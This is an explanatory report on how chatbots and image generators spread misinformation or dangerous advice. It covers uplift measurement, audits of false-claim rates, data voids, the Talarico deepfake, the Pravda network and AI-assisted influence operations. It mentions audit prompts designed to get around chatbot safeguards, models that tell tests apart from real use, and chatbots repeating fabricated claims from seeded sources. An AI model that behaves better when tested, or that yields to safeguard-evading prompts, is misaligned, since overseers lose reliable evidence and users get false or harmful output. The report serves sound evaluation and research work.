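# Misinformation and dangerous information from chatbots and image generators in use today

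## What are the two risks, and what would count as evidence of harm?

Chatbots are programs that hold written or spoken conversations, and image generators make pictures from descriptions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are among the best-known chatbots. Midjourney is an image generator, and ChatGPT and Gemini now make pictures too. Two of the harms people attribute to these systems are misinformation and dangerous information. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who passes it on. When someone spreads it to deceive, it is usually called disinformation. Dangerous information is advice that helps a person do serious harm. Much of this advice is dual-use, meaning it can serve good ends as well as bad ones. For example, a pharmacist and a poisoner could both use the same table of doses.

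### How the systems work

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers build one. They collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, then train the network on them for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, rewarding answers people prefer and penalising others. This later training produces much of a chatbot's helpful manner and many of its refusals, where the model declines a user's request. Finally, developers put the model inside a product with a chat window, filters and, usually, web search.

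Little of this procedure checks everyday statements for truth. Developers can reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify them, but nobody can do that for every claim about local election rules or drug interactions. The likely words are mostly the true ones on subjects that the training text covers well, but on obscure subjects the model can write an equally fluent sentence with an invented date. Web search helps a good deal because it gives the model current pages, though the answer then inherits their errors.

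Most image generators work by removing noise. Developers add random speckle to captioned pictures and train a network to predict the speckle so that a program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure speckle and cleans it up over many small steps, with the user's description guiding each one. Some newer systems instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. Neither method needs a photograph of the scene, so making a picture of a flood that never happened takes no more effort than making one of a real flood.

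ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, who were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to figures from OpenAI's Adam Fry summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the companies' own counts over different periods, and many people use both products, so the figures can't be added together. About half of US adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, so many people get answers from a language model without opening a chatbot.

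### Three roles

The same system can contribute to harm in different ways. Someone who wants to deceive people can use it to make a fake news article or a photograph of an event that never happened. It can give a wrong answer to someone who asks in good faith, for example about when the polls close. It can also advise someone who is planning harm and needs accurate answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class the deceiver and the planner as misuse, where people deliberately use a system to cause harm, and the wrong answer about polling hours as malfunction. The report's categories overlap, and so do these roles. For example, a propagandist can publish many false pages for a chatbot's search to find, so that a person asking in good faith receives disinformation.

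The distinction between the three roles matters because accuracy affects each differently. More accurate models give fewer false answers to honest questions, and for the same reason they give better advice to a poisoner. Accuracy matters little to a deceiver, who only needs the result to look real. So a finding that chatbots have become more reliable suggests less harm from false answers but possibly more from dangerous advice.

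### From an output to a harm

A troubling transcript is some distance from an injury or a swayed election. In most cases, four things have to happen:

1. The system produces the output instead of refusing or failing.
2. The output is good enough for its purpose: accurate, if it is advice to an attacker, or convincing, if it is a falsehood.
3. Somebody acts on it or believes it.
4. Harm follows that would not otherwise have happened.

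The chances at each step between a dangerous request and actual harm multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers nine dangerous requests in ten, that half the answers are correct, and that one person in a thousand who receives a correct answer uses it. Then about one request in 2,200 leads to an attempt based on correct advice, and some of those attempts would have happened anyway. The risk may still be serious, because a very small fraction of a billion users can be a lot of people, and for some harms a single success would be a catastrophe. But a high rate of answering dangerous requests implies very little about how often people act on the answers.

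Some harms take fewer steps because nobody has to be deceived. For example, a fake sexual image of a real person can injure that person even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Public discussion most often skips the last step. People wrote propaganda, doctored photographs and looked up poisons long before 2022. A chatbot adds harm only to the extent that the outcome is worse than it would have been without the chatbot, and estimating that requires some idea of what people would have done instead.

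### Uplift and the baseline

The usual measure of the difference is uplift: how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative, which is usually the internet. The result without the AI system is the baseline. As a formula,

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate at the baseline.

In an invented example, 200 amateurs each try to repair a broken pendulum clock in a weekend. Half of them, chosen at random, have the internet and a chatbot, and the other half have only the internet. The chatbot answers every question, mostly correctly. By Sunday evening, 34 of the 100 people with the chatbot have a working clock, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. The uplift, which is the difference between the two success rates, is four percentage points. It is small because most of what the chatbot wrote was also in online manuals, and the 66 chatbot users who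 failed lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Someone who read only the transcripts would see 100 people receiving expert help and might guess that the uplift was much larger.

Even the four-point difference is uncertain. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine points worse to seventeen points better, so the chatbot could be useless or very useful. Measuring a four-point effect reliably would take roughly 2,100 people in each group. Trials of dangerous skills are rarely close to that size, so a small trial that finds "no significant uplift" hasn't shown that there is no uplift.

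Researchers also report the quantity in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, some of which report a difference between groups and others a ratio. The choice can greatly change how large an effect looks. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the rate but adds only two percentage points, while a rise from 60% to 80% adds twenty points but increases the rate by only a third. To calculate the number of extra successes from either figure, one has to know how many people are trying, which a trial cannot measure.

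The word "uplift" is also used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute uses the word for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison. Uplift can also be negative, as when a chatbot confidently misleads a novice and lowers the success rate.

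Most of the argument, though, is about the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the usual practice is to compare with internet search. But internet search now includes AI, so a control group using an ordinary search engine may be reading a language model's summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes one workaround, which is to limit the control group to the sort of online resources that existed in 2023. That gives a cleaner comparison and measures what AI as a whole has added. Someone deciding whether to release one more model may want to know what it adds to the models already available, which a comparison with the internet of 2023 doesn't measure.

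Both questions are legitimate, but the second can mislead. If people succeed at some dangerous task 30% of the time with the old internet, and three successive models raise the figure to 34%, 38% and 42%, each developer can truthfully report an increase of four percentage points over the previous model, but none has reported the total increase of twelve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

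*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and alter, argues that a release adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This seems right for a single release, but it doesn't establish that the present level of risk is acceptable. The paper also criticizes most evaluations for still making no systematic comparison with any baseline. Without a stated baseline, a claim of uplift, or of no uplift, means little.

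### Four kinds of evidence

Public knowledge about these harms comes mostly from audits, company reports, incident records and controlled trials, which cover different steps between a system's output and any resulting harm.

In an audit, testers put a set list of questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. Audits are cheap and repeatable, and they give good evidence of whether the system produces a given output and whether that output is accurate. They don't show whether anyone would have believed or used the answer. The result also depends heavily on who wrote the questions, because questions designed to trip up a chatbot will produce more errors than ordinary users meet, and easy questions will produce fewer. States United, an American nonprofit concerned with elections, found no verifiable factual errors in 402 responses to common voter questions in early 2026, and limited this finding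 to those questions, three states and a few weeks. Some of the responses were only lists of links, which contain no claims to get wrong. Tests of dangerous abilities are also less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use.

Companies that run chatbots can see what real people ask for, which outside auditors cannot. OpenAI and others publish accounts of users they have banned, including the operators of influence operations (organised efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them). These reports are strong evidence that somebody with bad intentions tried to use the system and obtained certain outputs. Occasionally the investigators also follow the material onto social media and record how many people shared it. This is only weak evidence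 about the third step, because people can share something without believing it. The reports are also selective, since a company can describe only the operations it caught on its own service and chooses which of those to include. Its investigators cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded to their own machines. A count of banned accounts therefore gives a minimum for attempted misuse, and it can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved.

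Records of real incidents, such as court cases, police files and newspaper investigations, start with a harm that definitely occurred and trace it back to a chatbot. They rarely establish whether the harm would have occurred anyway. If half of American adults use chatbots, we would expect roughly half of American criminals to use them too, and some to have asked about their crimes, even if the answers made no difference. A chat log is much better evidence that the chatbot contributed when it shows the person learning something they demonstrably did not know and then acting on it.

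Collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are also poor guides to frequency. The OECD's count of events involving AI-generated content has risen steeply since 2021, but it draws on news coverage, so some of the rise may reflect journalists' much greater interest in AI. Incidents also go unrecorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the true number could be well above the recorded one, by an unknown amount.

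Only a controlled trial directly measures a difference from the baseline. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, or to read AI-written or other material, and then compare how well they perform or what they believe. Because assignment is random, a large enough gap between the groups must come from the AI and not from, say, keener people choosing to use it. This holds only if the groups stay separate, and a volunteer in the control group could use an AI system on their phone without the researchers noticing.

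Researchers disagree about how strict such trials should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a statistical threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, instead of the customary 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes nearly the opposite, that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies and that they should describe how AI changes what people do. Watching ten people closely may well show where they get stuck and whether the chatbot helps them get past it, but it cannot support the numerical estimates that decisions about releasing a model tend to rely on.

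Researchers don't observe the harm itself in a trial, however large. They cannot ethically let volunteers finish a weapon or swing a real election, so they use a harmless substitute task, or ask people's opinions right after they read the material they are given. Outside the laboratory, a propagandist must first get people to read the material. Most volunteers are also well-meaning and work for a few hours or weeks, while a determined attacker might work for a year. The result applies to the model the volunteers used, and by the time it is published, the public often has a different one.

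## How often do chatbots themselves repeat false claims?

Published error rates for chatbots range from zero to about 70%, mostly because testers asked different questions and counted different things as errors. In August 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and catalogues false stories, asked ten leading chatbots about ten false news claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the widely quoted figure that 35% of the answers repeated the false claim, up from 18% a year earlier.

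### What NewsGuard measures

The testers put each claim to a chatbot in three ways, as Euronews (2025) explained. They used a neutral prompt about the claim, a leading prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In an earlier audit, NewsGuard called the malicious kind the "malign actor" prompt and said its purpose was to generate disinformation. Ten claims make thirty prompts for each chatbot, and the headline rate combines the results from all of them.

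The 35% figure pools honest questions with requests to write fake articles. A chatbot that fulfills such a request helps someone deceive others but doesn't misinform the person who asked. The chance that an honest question gets a false answer is therefore probably a good deal lower than 35%.

NewsGuard also offers AI developers a remedy for the problem it grades them on, so alarming grades are good for its business. In the press release for the August audit, NewsGuard (2025) advertised its data as a way to fine-tune AI models and provide them with guardrails. The prompts come from its own database of false claims, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how NewsGuard arrives at its numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

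### Did chatbots really get twice as bad?

The chatbots gave no answer to 31% of the prompts in August 2024, but by August 2025 they answered all of them. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which means chatbots no longer have to decline questions about events that happened after their training data ended.

Out of every 100 prompts in 2024, 31 got no answer, 18 got a false answer and 51 got a correction. Of the 69 answers given, 18 were false, or 26%. If chatbots had also answered the 31 refused prompts, with the same error rate, they would have given eight more false answers, raising the total from 18 to 26. On that assumption, roughly half of the 17-point rise comes from chatbots answering more prompts and the other half from their answers becoming less accurate.

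The assumption is questionable, since chatbots presumably refused the harder prompts, about very recent or sensitive subjects. If 55% of the refused prompts would have produced a falsehood, answering more prompts would explain the entire rise without the chatbots having become any worse.

Corrections also became more common, rising from 51 to 65 in every 100 prompts. On NewsGuard's broader measure, which counts a refusal as a failure, the chatbots improved, from 49% to 35%. The press release gives both figures under a subheading that includes the words "average fail rate doubles". A false answer is surely worse than none, because someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. Whether users are better off with 14 more corrections and 17 more falsehoods per 100 prompts depends on how much worse it is.

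The comparison between the two Augusts is shaky because the rate varies so much from month to month. In June 2025 it was 28%, as Talbot and Olson reported in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025). It fell to 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and rose to 35% in August. Some months' false claims are probably harder than others', since the whole industry is unlikely to have improved by eight points in one month and deteriorated by fifteen in the next. The three hundred answers concern only ten claims, and when one chatbot repeats a false claim, several others tend to repeat it too.

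Chatbots repeated false claims at a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, about the same as in June 2025, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but its announcement of that round gave no rate (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). These results show no clear trend.

Differences between chatbots are larger, but they are measured no more precisely. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%. Those percentages amount to three and five answers out of thirty. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

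### Compared with a search engine

Chatbots did much better in another test that used NewsGuard's material. In July 2026, NewsGuard worked with NPR, the American public broadcaster, on 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran or their allies had spread since December. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, but no malicious version, and asked six chatbots and four search engines all 30 questions. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

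NPR graded most of the remaining quarter of answers "muddled". It checked whether an answer's opening was accurate, whether the body properly examined the claim at any point, and whether the conclusion was right. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunking, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such thing, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 180 chatbot answers failed to challenge the narrative at all. The failure rate is therefore 7% if only complete failures count, or roughly 25% if muddled answers count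 too.

The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. NPR's grading was lenient, because a page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false links and one correction passed, though a hurried reader might well click on a false one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which could be expected to do badly on Russian propaganda. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed at the same rate as the chatbots.

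The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They debunked a majority of the narratives but failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's were mostly wrong.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare ones that don't represent normal use. The second point is correct, so the 7% and 25% figures don't estimate the error rate an average user meets. It affects the comparison between chatbots and search engines less, because both faced the same rare questions. On this evidence, a chatbot with web access is at least as good a place to start checking a suspicious story as a page of search results.

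### Questions that voters ask

Audits of chatbots' answers about elections are closer to everyday use. The largest suggests that chatbots are better at rejecting well-known false claims than at getting routine details right.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models in June 2026. For each of ten American states, its researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five loaded ones built on false or disputed claims, such as mass voting by noncitizens. They put every question to each model in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that no model affirmed the false claims in the loaded questions more than 4% of the time. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also found that chatbots consistently resisted election conspiracies,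 according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

On the ordinary questions in English, 6% of the answers were wrong and another 6% were out of date. A further 16% were correct at the core but left out something, such as a deadline or a required step, that a person could lose their vote by missing. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. ISD's headline figure of 29% combines all three kinds of answer, so it is nearly five times the share that were simply wrong. ISD also picked states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where old information is most likely to mislead, and asked each question only once.

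States United found no factual errors in early 2026, but its measure was narrow and didn't count omissions. Its first round, in autumn 2025, found errors in 6.9% of the answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. The second round covered three states instead of six, so the two aren't fully comparable. Many of the error-free answers were also not very useful. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 89% of the lists left out at least one declared candidate, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers. ISD's graders would probably have marked many of these answers as incomplete.

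At the other extreme, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots, and 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. "At least one error" is a demanding standard for a long answer. In a hypothetical case where each answer makes fifteen factual statements and each statement has a 97% chance of being right, 37% of answers would contain an error, though nearly everything in them would be true. The 90% figure is even harder to interpret, because people disagree about what counts as a biased answer or a poor source.

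Voters may also see different answers from the ones that auditors grade. ISD tested five of its six models through developer interfaces, which let programmers easily send thousands of questions automatically, rather than through the ordinary consumer apps. The researchers acknowledge that the apps may run different instructions, filters or election safeguards. The companies could settle the matter by publishing error rates from their apps.

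Most of these tests were in English, which probably makes the chatbots look more accurate than they are. In ISD's audit, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. In a seven-language audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, chatbots failed more than 50% of the time in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures.

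### When only the liars have written about it

Most of the answers in these audits relied on web search. When asked about the news, a chatbot typically runs one or more searches and writes an answer from the pages that match best. For a well-covered subject, those pages include reliable accounts. But if someone asks about a scandal that a propagandist invented last week, the closest matches come from the people who made it up, because reputable outlets haven't covered it. Researchers call such a topic a data void, meaning that little reliable material about it exists online, so false material fills the search results. The term comes from work on search engines, which have had the same problem for years. A chatbot can make the problem worse by blending the pages into one confidently worded paragraph, whereas a list of links at least shows the reader unfamiliar web addresses.

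The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned a test of AI models on topics that its researchers had confirmed were data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, did so in 71%, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). These figures give some idea of how often models repeat such claims when users ask about these topics, but they don't measure how often users ask about them.

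Claude's results vary widely with the questions. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, it repeated one false claim in ten. ISD found that about a third of its answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. On GDI's topics, it repeated contested or false claims in seven answers out of ten. The tests used different versions of Claude, but that probably doesn't explain the sevenfold difference between the NewsGuard and GDI results.

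Fact checks appear to help chatbots reject false claims. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues looked at false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, Abu-Fadel reports. Other coverage may explain some of that gap, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already attracting attention, and other people write about those too.

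Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers changed after it published a fact check. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini just before publication and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled pictures (Full Fact, 2026). The charity doesn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. All the models that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged aircraft window corrected their answers once the fact check was online. With a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one version of Gemini changed their answers, but two other versions of Gemini still called it real.

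OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the charity had tested outdated models, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already available for Gemini to find, so its retest is weak evidence of what a user would have seen on the first day.

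Chatbots can get breaking news wrong even when there is plenty of coverage. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site repeated the story. Six days after it first appeared, Talbot and Olson asked eleven chatbots about it with a neutral question, and six presented it as fact. Preferring established outlets would not have prevented the error, since some of them had repeated the story. The testers found that it was false by checking the flight numbers themselves and writing to the tracking company.

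### The Talarico video

An incident in the 2026 midterm campaign went through all these stages in about a day. James Talarico was the Democratic candidate in a close Senate race in Texas, where early voting began on 19 October. He had taught middle school in San Antonio.

On 20 October, an X account using the name of one of Talarico's real former pupils posted a video in which a man appeared to accuse Talarico of sexually assaulting him. The accusation was false, and the video was almost certainly AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group.

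By the next morning, a chatbot could still find very little except the video and people's reactions to it. When NewsGuard asked about such an accusation, Gemini and Copilot presented it as real, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Google's search summary did the same, citing pages that contained nothing on the subject.

The same day, the American fact-checking site Lead Stories called the former pupil. He said that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him and that he had been a great teacher. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) also records a search of Google News and Yahoo News that found no matching reports from established outlets, which is a sign of a data void.

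The question was awkward for a chatbot because someone had, in a sense, accused Talarico, but the accuser was a fake person on an anonymous account. A good answer would have said that the only accusation came from an unverified post and that no news organisation had confirmed it. A chatbot can give that answer without establishing the truth, as long as it detects how little evidence its sources provide.

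Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than social media could. The point about authority is reasonable, but there is no evidence for the broader audience. The 850,000 views were of the video on X, and nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked their chatbots about Talarico that morning. The episode does show that widely used chatbots will repeat a day-old fabrication about a candidate during voting.

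Brandt also thinks it unclear whether the group was aiming at chatbots at all or merely benefited from them.

### Is Russia feeding the chatbots on purpose?

The same doubt applies to a longer-running dispute about the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools with Russian propaganda. Its testers had found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that Moscow was "grooming" the chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI models would absorb them in training or find them through search. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) later stated as fact that the network was designed for this purpose.

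Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, and found little support for it. On a single day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of these used the site to back up a falsehood.

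Alyukov and colleagues base their argument mainly on which questions produced those 34 citations. Three of the 13 questions were broad ones that journalists have covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to these cited a Pravda site. All the citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They reason that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of questions, whereas data voids would produce them only on narrow ones.

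They also criticise the method behind the 33% figure. They write that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its grading rules, that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it had counted some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They themselves asked only neutrally worded yes-or-no questions, which probably explains part of the difference between 33% and 5%.

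But 13 questions are very few, as the researchers acknowledge, and the two explanations overlap more than the paper's title suggests. A data void explains why a chatbot reads a Pravda page, but not why the page exists. A deliberate campaign to feed chatbots through web search would also produce citations confined to obscure topics, because it would succeed mainly where nobody else had written anything. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument, based on what the network publishes. A network built to exploit data voids ought to concentrate on niche topics, but this one copies and translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject.

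On balance, the study suggests that "infected" was a considerable overstatement, at least for the models of early 2025. It doesn't establish what the network's owners intended. The risk may have grown since then. In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on 20 Russian and Iranian falsehoods. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot* reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 15% of cases, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in only 4% of comparable prompts. The increase could be due to more seeding, a change in how Claude searches the web, or chance in which claims were tested.

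Deliberate seeding is likely to become more common, whatever the Pravda network's original purpose. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that campaigns now think about how to format their material so that AI models are more likely to use it. Companies have done the equivalent for search engines for decades.

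## Who has used chatbots to produce propaganda, and did it reach anyone?

Governments, opposition groups and advertising firms have all used chatbots to write propaganda. Most of the campaigns that investigators have traced reached almost no one. The few that reached more people usually did so through a news outlet, a radio station or an account that already had followers.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory forecast how language models would change influence operations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy summarise the forecast in *Cheap Tricks* (2025), a report for Graphika, a company that tracks such operations. The researchers expected more groups to run operations and more of them to hire outside firms. They also thought campaigns would become larger and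 cheaper and use new tactics, such as automated one-to-one conversations, and that the content would be more persuasive and harder to detect.

The predictions about cost and scale have largely come true. The prediction about content is harder to judge, partly because nobody can count the operations that went undetected.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually grade an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI to investigate influence operations. The scale has six categories:

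1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but doesn't break out into real communities.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other public figures amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

Stop News, a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, is in Category Two. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes operators using ChatGPT to write French articles praising Russia's role in Africa, English articles criticising Ukraine, and scripts for videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Their main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four retweets.

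OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three because several British websites appeared to be its partners. OpenAI lowered the rating after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that Stop News's operators had added material to those sites without the owners' knowledge.

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The 50 videos on one of the operation's YouTube channels had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them. An article on a small regional news site can qualify for Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it. The scale also doesn't measure whether people believed what they saw.

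### Before and after AI at DC Weekly

The best evidence of what AI adds to a propaganda operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) obtained a nearly complete record of its posts for *Generative propaganda*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes with the articles, including a note that the article was cynical about NATO and the American government.

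Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they compared against an earlier, busier period, which makes the 2.4 figure more conservative. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

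The content didn't become more persuasive, although the 2023 forecast had predicted it would, but the operators produced more than twice as much of it without making it less persuasive. That is a substantial gain for a propagandist, if AI was the cause. The study had no comparison site, and the researchers acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time. The site also had much more to write about after Hamas attacked Israel, less than three weeks after the switch.

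The study measured how much the site published, not how many people read it. The operators probably used the rewritten news mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, where they could place more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the invented story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

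DC Weekly belonged to the operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico video. The group specialises in false accusations from supposed witnesses and whistleblowers, which it spreads through new accounts, imitation news sites and influencers. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, its network of websites, also known as CopyCop, added more than 200 sites in 2025 and has links to Russian military intelligence. They found that the network's posts received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM concluded that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if few people read the websites but an occasional hoax spreads widely when someone with a large following repeats it.

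### More propaganda, few readers

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations from Russia, China and elsewhere. They found that AI helped the operations produce more content faster, but the results were often poor, with broken text, bad grammar and stiff artificial presenters. Few real people engaged with the operations. They concluded that earlier expectations of sophisticated, convincing campaigns were largely overstated.

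Graphika sells intelligence about influence operations, so it has little reason to play them down. But it could study only operations that somebody had found, and sloppy ones are easier to find. If AI had made some propaganda good enough to go unnoticed, as the forecast predicted, Graphika would have missed it.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

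The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it failed. OpenAI searched for it online and found a YouTube channel whose most popular video on the subject had four views, and a cartoon on the art-sharing site Pixiv with 108. The user said social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Other reports by the same user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models that the operators ran themselves. Much of this effort went into harassing dissidents. The user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive, and OpenAI found evidence of such a campaign in 2023. The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of such harassment, because a campaign to frighten one person doesn't need a large audience.

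OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other China-linked campaigns that tried to influence the American debate about AI. The people behind the first probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to make comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no meaningful spread to a wider audience. The second campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of its posts received little or no engagement, and OpenAI put it in Category One, the lowest on its scale of impact.

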